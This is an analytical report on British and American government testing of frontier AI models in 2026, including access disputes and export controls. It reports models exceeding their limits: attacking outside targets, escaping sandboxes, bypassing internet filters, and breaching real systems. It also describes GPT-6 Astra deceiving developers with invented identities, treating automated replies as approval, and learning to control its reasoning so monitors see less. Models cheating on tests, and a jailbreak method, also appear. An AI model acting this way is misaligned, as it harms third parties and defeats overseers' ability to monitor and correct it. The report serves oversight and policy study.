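The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a scale that combines results from several hacking tests. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher. Kimi K3's position is uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited the institutes to a few tests, and they called the whole assessment preliminary. They found that the model's safeguards did not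 stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The assessment shows that the partnership had survived the halt to CAISI's reports and the suspension of the technology deal, and that the two institutes could agree on results and publish them within a week. They must also have shared at least the average scores of the American models in the comparison, since both issued the results under their names.

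UK AISI also lists the Kimi K3 assessment among its own publications. The assessment is weaker evidence that the partnership still covered unreleased American models, the ones Washington would need AISI's help with. Kimi K3 was public and Chinese, so no American company had secrets at stake. The administration also had good reason to welcome the main finding, that China's newest model was well behind the best American ones. A joint report about a dangerous flaw in an American product would better test what the partners are still willing to publish.

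### What officials may know without publishing it

CAISI's silence since officials ordered it to stop publishing is weak evidence that the US government knows little about American models, because CAISI would publish nothing however much it had learned. Its silence before June 2026 was somewhat better evidence, because CAISI was then free to publish and might have been expected to do so if it had found something important.

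Other evidence suggests that officials know more than they have published. CAISI has completed over 40 evaluations, but the public has seen the results of only a few. In April The Daily Signal cited an Axios report that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had then offered to only about 40 organisations. The intelligence agencies had also tried the model on their classified systems.

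In June the Commerce Department restricted two newer Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It has not shared whatever knowledge of the models it acted on. Members of both parties wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations behind the decision, the legal authority for it and the conditions for restoring access, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo. The lawmakers could not tell whether the department had relied on thorough testing by CAISI or the NSA, which might have given it good grounds, on Anthropic's own safety documents, or on very little.

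The public record supports the claim that American officials have access and use it, but not any claim about how good their evidence is. Secrecy makes that evidence harder to correct. In the International Network's pilot, the teams found out why their scores differed only by comparing code and answers. Few people can check a classified benchmark this way. AISI could do so if the NSA shared its results with the UK, but neither government has said whether it does.

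Secret findings may also fail to reach the Americans who need them, just as Mythos Preview had not reached CISA by late April. Trump's order tries to fix this by giving CISA a role in designing the framework and letting the government help choose trusted partners. A hospital or state government outside that group would still depend on published findings, which in the spring of 2026 came mostly from AISI.

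The US government's own testing is probably strongest in hacking, where the NSA has expertise that AISI lacks and a formal role under the June 2026 order. There is less public evidence of independent American work on biology and on testing safeguards, and less funding for it. CAISI's agreements also cover other national security risks, but AISI did the long work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, and nothing in the order would lead an American agency to repeat it.

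Executive Order 14110 required companies to give officials information about training. Neither Trump's order nor the agreements, as NIST describes them, guarantees that kind of information. Trump's order lets a developer consult the government about a model "under development", which could mean an early checkpoint, but a developer that waited until the model was nearly finished would also comply. The order has no provision for companies to disclose how much computing power they used, what behaviour they rewarded or what went wrong during training.

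## GPT-6 Astra and what testers learn about training

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the highest level for hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. AISI tested it before release and found that it sometimes attacked outsiders without being asked. OpenAI also paused parts of its training twice between July and September, after agents got past the restrictions meant to contain them. A government could learn a good deal about Astra from AISI's tests, but the tests did not cover what had gone wrong in OpenAI's training or what the company was training next.

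### A test modelled on real attacks

In a supply-chain attack, a hacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI designed a new test around such attacks because models had recently carried them out against real open-source projects. In its own hacking test that summer, AISI also found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI explained that AISI had connected the agents to the live internet so they could download tools, but had not told them exactly how they could use it.

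The new test recreated this ambiguity in a simulation. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models generated the responses to Astra's actions, so it could not reach a real system. AISI tested Astra with its cyber classifiers off and could read the model's raw reasoning.

OpenAI published the first results on launch day. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI published its own account on 28 September, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the main figures. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and Astra did so in 29.2%. Astra invented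 identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

The 29.2% is more than twice the 12% implied by OpenAI's launch-day figures. The reason is unclear, but AISI was still running follow-up experiments in early September, so the later figure may come from a revised test.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model ever did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A supervisor who read the requests could have stopped many of these attacks.

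The main doubt about the test is whether Astra had detected that its environment was simulated. Its reasoning often included this possibility and sometimes identified real errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly determined that nobody can be harmed, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But AISI pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions in real incidents. A model could therefore harm a real target that it had mistaken for a simulated one.

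### A disagreement about Astra's behaviour

OpenAI's headline claim was that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it was more likely to do what its developers intended. OpenAI supported this with its own test, in which it gave both models some of the hardest tasks from a public hacking benchmark and planted a vulnerable server nearby that held the answer. At its maximum reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the server in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of runs.

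Sol was an easy model to improve on. In July, AISI found that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of hacking tests, compared with 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Yet in AISI's new test, Astra completed supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

Both results could be right. OpenAI's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions, and Astra may have learned to leave nearby servers alone without learning to do the same for the wider internet. Astra is also a better hacker, so it could finish attacks that Sol might have started and abandoned. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because Astra engaged in attack activities more often overall, and opening a fake account takes little skill.

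OpenAI's headline claims alone would have given an American official too favourable a picture of Astra. AISI's test corrected that picture, and OpenAI deserves some credit for including the early results in its safety document. But AISI could not tell from the test which part of Astra's training had failed to carry over. AISI wrote that it had learned what to look for from earlier incidents, and that the problem of finding new kinds of failure remained unsolved.

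### What only the developer could see

Companies monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, which works less well if a model can control what it writes there. OpenAI tested whether models could do this by giving them a question and an instruction about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and lowercase letters. In medium-length reasoning, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

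An outside tester could run the same test on the finished model. AISI took a related measurement, which suggested that the length of task Astra could manage without writing out any reasoning had grown about tenfold. OpenAI could go further because it had the checkpoints. It found that Astra's control over its reasoning had grown during reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Earlier models had not shown this pattern.

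Finding the cause requires still more information. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward the model for how its reasoning looked, and that the model's architecture is not responsible, but it is still investigating. An outsider would need the reward records and probably some of the code to check this. The cause matters for the next model. OpenAI wrote that if monitoring kept getting worse at this rate, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

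The system card's section on data and training is only a few paragraphs long. It explains in general terms that OpenAI filters its data and uses reinforcement learning, and gives no figure for computing power.

### OpenAI stops training twice

The trouble began well before AISI's results appeared. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, traces it to about May, when models in training found a way to reach the internet without authorisation. In July, agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal hacking evaluations and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not among the models involved.

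OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company used the time to isolate its training systems better, monitor them more closely and raise its standards for alignment. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs for longer.

OpenAI intended the largest training run for future versions of Astra. AISI was examining the model about to be released, so even a thorough examination would not cover the model that run would produce.

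The second pause came within a month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

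### The dates side by side

How much an early look at Astra could have told officials about these events depends partly on when AISI got access, and OpenAI's account of the test does not give the dates. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in 2025, and that METR had two weeks with an OpenAI coding model. If Astra followed the same pattern, AISI would have first had access between 20 and 27 August. It may have had longer, since it was preparing a new test.

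The table uses that estimate. Its last column applies Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110, assuming that the order is still in force and that OpenAI's work exceeded its computing threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Event | When the public learned | Report due under the old order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August | OpenAI plans its largest reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | Yes, while the run was still planned |
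| About May | Models in training reach the internet | After 21 July | None specific to the incident |
| July | Agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July | None specific to the incident |
| July or August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | 18 August | None specific to the pause |
| Perhaps 20–27 August | AISI receives Astra | 3 September | OpenAI's own red-team results |
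| 28 August | The largest run restarts | 1 September | Already reported as planned |
| 20 September | An agent in training gets past an internet filter | By 25 September | None specific to the incident |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses more work on its most capable models | By 25 September | None specific to the pause |

A tester who received Astra on the estimated dates would have started work after the first pause was announced and finished before the second. The tester could not have learned of either pause by examining the finished model.

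Under the old order, officials would have known about the largest run before it started and could have asked how OpenAI was securing it. They might not have heard about the pauses any sooner than the public did. If the Commerce Department's proposed rule used calendar quarters for reporting, a notice covering 20 September would have been due after the end of that month, and by then newspapers had already reported the incident. Officials could have asked about security failures in follow-up questions, but the order did not require companies to report each failure as it happened.

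It is unclear whether the rule would have covered the run, because the rule counted each run separately and OpenAI has not published how much computing this one used.

The table also leaves out events that never became public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If he is right, the public has dates for only a small share of those incidents.

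### Whether governments knew first

In early August OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also promised to work with "relevant government agencies" to test what the model could do. Officials in London and Washington therefore knew about the pause by then, at least from the public announcement.

OpenAI has not said whether it told a government about the two-week pause before announcing it. *Path to Astra* describes the pause and the restart on 28 August without mentioning notice to officials about either, but this omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI gave none.

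Both governments had reason to be in touch with OpenAI at the time. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair that his institute had tested Astra before its release. OpenAI had also submitted the model for American review. People who work with a company every day may well hear that its engineers have stopped a training run, but neither the testing nor the submission establishes that AISI, CAISI or the NSA heard about this one, or about the incident on 20 September.

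A government can also find out by being the victim. In late September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into his country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. It is unclear whether his officials noticed the breach themselves or heard about it from OpenAI.

### A later version of the same model

AISI then tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November. The institute had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than its earlier ranges and no attack route planted in advance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 of computing, compared with 15.4 hours and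 $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These results need qualifying because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a router fault gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. But both versions appear to have faced the same network, so it is still informative that GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as the other version.

AISI cannot tell from this why the newer version was better. It may have come from the large run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August, or OpenAI may have improved it in some other way. A government trying to predict when the next version will arrive would need to know which, because a long training run and a small adjustment to an existing model take very different amounts of time.

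The findings moved quickly within the British government. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the prime minister received them before speaking publicly about human control of AI on 30 November, the day before publication. It does not mention whether anyone in Washington also received them.

### Private assessors inside OpenAI

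In November 2026 OpenAI gave four private organisations a closer view of its training than any government tester is known to have. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what an assessment needs, these organisations can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. OpenAI linked the arrangement to its promises under the White House accord on AI, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September.

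METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This may or may not be the run that OpenAI held back in August. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will have researchers at OpenAI analysing models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after its main training.

Apollo, which tests models for deception, will see training data, records of flagged behaviour and some unreleased models. OpenAI gave Apollo three days for its earlier test of Astra, and the version tested showed signs of detecting the evaluation in up to half of its samples. Astra misbehaved far less often than Sol in one of Apollo's tests, but Apollo warned that this was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Training records could show whether OpenAI had already seen the behaviour that Apollo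 found, and how it responded.

Outside testers had received checkpoints before. In a survey reply published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI wrote that third-party assessors had tested early and near-final checkpoints of its o3 model. OpenAI also supplied early checkpoints of GPT-5. But early checkpoints mainly let testers start sooner. The new agreements appear to let assessors compare several checkpoints and see the data and rewards used in training between them.

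The assessors still work on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI chose them and decides what each one needs to see. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although some will also be published. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. It is unclear whether they will also have to approve the new reports.

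No government tester is publicly known to have equal access. AISI comes closest in one respect, because its staff have attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use on their own models. There is no public sign that this work includes the training data or rewards. CAISI's renegotiated agreement with OpenAI could provide for more access, but its text is secret. American officials will probably learn what METR finds about OpenAI's largest training run when METR publishes its report, unless OpenAI briefs them privately.

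## The withholding of new models from the British institute in autumn 2026

AISI could test Astra because OpenAI was willing to share it and the US government did not stop it from doing so. In 2026 Washington twice interfered with foreign access to new American models, first through a binding order in June and then through an informal request to OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in September. That month Anthropic released a model that AISI had not been able to test beforehand.

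### The export controls of June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards. A limited group had access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Three days after the Fable 5 launch, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told the company by letter to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers instead of trying to sort them by nationality.

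The letter was an export control directive. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the directive could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in London. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the directive was justified by concern over "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to American national security.

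Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders have no official account to compare with Anthropic's.

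No exemption for AISI is publicly known, and the words "any foreign national" would cover its British staff. AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, as had the US government and several private organisations. Anthropic said that these testers and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. AISI was therefore one of the few bodies that could have given the Commerce Department an independent opinion on how serious the new technique was. If the directive applied to AISI, the institute could no longer run the model to find out. AISI ran a hacking test on Mythos 5 that summer, but it is unclear whether this was before, during or after the restrictions.

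The controls lasted less than three weeks. The department had lifted them by 1 July, still without explaining them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is little evidence of how Fable would resist a different one.

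### Mythos 5.1 stays in the United States

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive work. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. The government therefore seems to have had a say in who received the model, though Anthropic has not said whether officials asked it to leave AISI out.

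The *Financial Times* reported that AISI had not been able to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organisations had. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the *Financial Times* they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

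AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so AISI had not been singled out. He added that AISI talked daily with companies including Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes his assurance that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", though AISI could test such a range and still miss an important model. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation. This is compatible with the letter, because AISI could know who was excluded without knowing why.

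Like any customer, AISI could still use Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model. But Fable's safeguards block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, which are among the capabilities AISI most wants to measure. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when the later Fable 5.2 blocks such a request, an older Claude model answers instead. If Fable 5.1 worked the same way, a tester who asked it for an exploit would have been measuring the older model. To test these capabilities in the new model, AISI needed Mythos 5.1 or another version with reduced safeguards.

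With access to Mythos 5.1, AISI could have checked independently whether the model behaved better than Mythos 5, which AISI had seen go beyond the limits of a test that summer. Anthropic later compared several models in more than 1,800 scenarios set in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also disclosed that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it was not supposed to reach, an incident the company rated low in severity.

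### The White House asks to go first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its head, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard.

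A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy with every new frontier model.

If the policy was that allies must wait until the American review is complete, it is hard to reconcile with events earlier in the year. AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards in the same weeks as the US government, and it tested Astra before release. American agencies may have received both models a little earlier than AISI, in which case the policy was only about who went first. The dates that would settle this are not public.

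None of the accounts mentions a legal basis for withholding the models. The voluntary June 2026 order offers the government a first look at covered frontier models, but it does not let officials stop a company from showing a model to an ally. The export control directive did have legal force, and Anthropic complied with it on the day it arrived. Both companies had seen how quickly the government could cut off customers' access to a model, which may have made them more willing to agree to a request.

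AISI could not require companies to give it access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation could change that. Such a law might not help much if it conflicted with an American export control, because a company would then have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

The White House had asked for a delay, and AISI would in principle receive each model after the American review. But for a body that tests models before release, a delay can have the same effect as a refusal. AISI reportedly had seven days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. If American agencies had taken that week and Anthropic had kept to its launch date, AISI would have received the model at the same time as the public. Anthropic did not permanently refuse to share Mythos 5.1 either, but the model's release ended AISI's chance to warn anyone before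 launch.

The known effect on AISI's testing was limited:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes, including its safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not publicly confirmed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes, the model they share |

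Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI is known to have missed. ITPro treated the three models of 22 September as a second loss for the institute, but they were already on sale when Politico published its story, and neither company has confirmed that it kept them from AISI. It is unclear whether the White House request caused the withholding. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it did, while Mint reports only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request.

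The British government did not object in public. It said that AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Officials played down the effect of the request. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week proposing that Britain act as an honest broker between nations on AI, with AISI taking a leading part.

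### Access restored in October

The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in a speech in London the next day that Britain had been working with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The word "retain" was consistent with the government's earlier statements, since ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

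Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, the interval between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. The interruption may have been longer. Officials could have made the request well before Politico heard of it, and AISI had by then been without Mythos 5.1 for almost six weeks.

Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", but The Indian Express noted that he did not list them all. He named only Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had announced at the end of September. Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so the tests of Argon were not evidence that either company had resumed sharing its models.

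The terms of the new arrangement are not public. American agencies may still test models first but finish sooner, or AISI may now receive models at the same time. It is also unknown whether the two governments reached any agreement on models with reduced safeguards or on what AISI may publish. According to NDTV Profit, the *Telegraph* attributed the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, who himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III at which ministers spoke to technology executives.

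When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models. He had good reason to be cautious, because Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to draw up a single set of global principles for frontier AI, and Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The White House had already suspended the technology deal over unrelated trade disputes, so it could plausibly restrict AISI's access again in a disagreement over AI rules.

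The best evidence that AISI had regained access came on 9 November, when Anthropic released the models described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). AISI had tested the underlying model before release, as had METR and another private tester, Frontier Design. Anthropic was therefore again sharing its most capable type of model with the British. AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 1 December. OpenAI had let AISI test that model with the safeguards disabled, which was more access than customers got.

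### The cost to Washington

While AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1, it could not have passed findings about the model to the US government under the 2024 memorandum or published them for American companies to read. Nobody can say whether the United States lost any information as a result, because AISI might have found nothing that the American testers had missed.

Its work after the restoration gives a better idea of what Washington could lose. AISI built Zero Energy, the hardened network on which it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Its only instruction to the models was to gain administrative control of the research systems. According to Help Net Security, they devised experiments, combined what they had learned from different systems and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Peter Haigh of Britain's National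 Cyber Security Centre concluded that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks on their own. He expected models with downloadable weights to have similar abilities during 2027.

American companies use much of the same software, and anyone in the United States could read these results. If the September request had remained in force, AISI might have started its tests and published the results later, and American companies would have had less time to prepare.

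American officials would receive fewer British findings about unreleased American models if AISI moved away from pre-release testing, even if Washington never restricted the institute again and companies were willing to share the models. AISI has not announced such a shift, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it can no longer take early access for granted. They suggest that the institute should also do more research in fields such as verification and support British companies that test AI, and they note that any shift away from pre-release testing would free staff for other work.

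There is a serious case for the White House's position. A model that can find unknown flaws is most dangerous before the owners of vulnerable systems have had time to repair them. In the spring, Mythos Preview had reportedly found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. Each additional organisation that holds a model with reduced safeguards increases the risk that someone could steal or misuse it, and a friendly government can be hacked too. A head start of a few weeks would let American agencies fix their own systems first. They would also assess the model themselves and might have little left to learn from AISI.

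This is a better argument for a short delay than for excluding AISI until after a release. American agencies could test the model for the first few weeks and AISI could test it for the next few, if the developer allowed enough time for both. Developers would dislike the wait, but the US government would get its head start and could still receive a warning from AISI before the public release.

The claim that the US government would no longer need AISI depends on how good American tests are. It is more convincing for hacking, where the NSA has expertise, than for biological safeguards, which AISI spent months testing at OpenAI. A British team working on the same model might find a weakness in such safeguards that American reviewers missed, but only if the October arrangement leaves AISI enough time before release.

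## Arguments for and against relying on foreign testers

Even if AISI keeps its access to American models, the US government has to decide how much to depend on a foreign body for knowledge of them. The public record documents some of its present dependence, but other claims are inferences from gaps in that record:

| Claim | Documented or inferred? |
|---|---|
| AISI gave CAISI results on the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before CAISI had announced any access of its own | Documented, in Anthropic's model card |
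| CAISI used AISI's testing software and a private AISI jailbreak in 2024 | Documented, in the joint reports |
| The assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 relied partly on a British cyber range | Documented, in the published assessment |
| American officials needed AISI to learn how well OpenAI's biological safeguards worked | Inferred; OpenAI named no American tester, but it could have briefed CAISI itself |
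| AISI's findings influenced the June 2026 order | Inferred; accounts from the time point to Anthropic's own briefings |
| Washington lost information when AISI missed Claude Mythos 5.1 | Inferred; American organisations had tested the model |

Most of the documented dependence is on tools and methods. Claims about secret findings on unreleased models would matter more to a security official, but they are mostly inferred.

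### The advantages of British testing

AISI already has the staff and money that CAISI lacks. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. CAISI could not catch up quickly even with a larger budget. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to attract them for temporary "tours of duty". In the meantime, American officials can use work that British taxpayers pay for, though they benefit only from the findings they receive.

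A second tester can also catch mistakes by the first one or by the developer. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", and AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra corrected the favourable picture in OpenAI's headline claims. But testers can make mistakes too. In July AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a team that doesn't look for cheating may credit a model with skills it lacks.

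If two teams each have a 70% chance of finding a particular weakness and work independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one will find it. CAISI and AISI have shared software and attacks, so they aren't fully independent and the real gain would be smaller. This gain supports having two testers, but it doesn't support depending on a foreign one. If CAISI stopped testing something because AISI already tested it, the US government would again have only one measurement.

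AISI is also further from American politics. The Trump administration removed one CAISI director after four days and reportedly told the centre to stop publishing. It could not do either to AISI. CAISI's purpose has also shifted. At a hearing early in 2026, Kratsios wanted it to focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, but by July he was praising its "important work of testing and evaluation". At the earlier hearing, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to set up a new agency.

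However, AISI is tied to British politics, since Burnham has made it central to his campaign for global AI rules. It also cannot avoid American politics while it tests American models, as the White House request in September showed.

AISI publishes much of what it finds, while the White House shows its own review framework only to selected companies and researchers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this, in the same week that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large developers. Still, reading a public report hardly counts as dependence, since US officials can do it without any commitment from the UK government.

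Developers would have less work if governments accepted each other's tests. A company that supplies models with reduced safeguards has to protect them and answer questions from every team that receives them. Microsoft now deals with two governments, because CAISI and AISI each announced an agreement with it on 5 May 2026. But the White House wants American agencies to test new models regardless of what AISI does, so companies would save little work. Repeating the tests is also useful because the second measurement can check the first. Sharing tools saves some of the effort but makes the measurements less independent.

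### The risks of depending on it

The US government has no legal right to what AISI learns, because the 2024 memorandum appears to be only a statement of intent. CAISI has no right to see American models either, but Congress could give it one by law. Congressional committees can already subpoena American executives, but they could not compel a civil servant in London to testify. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs who have promised to investigate AI companies.

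Developers' contracts with AISI may also forbid it to share its findings. This is an inference, since no developer is publicly known to have blocked a transfer to CAISI, and AISI did share its results on the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI now has agreements with five companies and can ask them directly for anything AISI is not allowed to share. A secrecy clause would do more harm if the company had no agreement with CAISI, as was the case with Meta in May.

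Britain chooses what AISI studies. The institute's 2026 publications include work on chatbots that flatter their users, on whether AI systems admit to being AI, and on how much AI helps office workers. None of these is likely to be a priority for the NSA. But AISI also studies many dangers that worry American officials. In July it estimated that two leading models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI published its own report on GLM-5.2 the same month. The more serious problem is that AISI tests only some models, and American officials could complain but could not order it to test one it had left out.

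A company or either government can also cut off AISI's access. The events of September are good evidence for this risk. But part of the threat came from the US government, which could make AISI a more reliable source by not interfering with it. The US government has less control over the companies, though they could stop cooperating with CAISI just as easily. It also can't control the British government, which might share less if the two disagreed over AI rules, although no such refusal is publicly known.

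Free information from a foreign tester may weaken the case for funding an American one. CAISI's funding did not rise between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, FedScoop reported, although the models became far more capable. This is consistent with the argument but does not prove it, because Congress could have kept the budget flat for many other reasons. When Obernolte and Kratsios discussed the centre's needs in July, they talked about its workload and the difficulty of recruiting. AISI may even strengthen the case for funding CAISI, since lawmakers can point to how much more Britain spends.

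### Security and the incident at AISI

Each additional organisation with access to a sensitive model increases the risk that someone will steal it or lose control of it. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* suggested that such concerns about foreign governments might have prompted the September request. This is an inference, because the official Politico quoted spoke of securing American systems first. However, AISI had given critics an example of these risks the month before the request.

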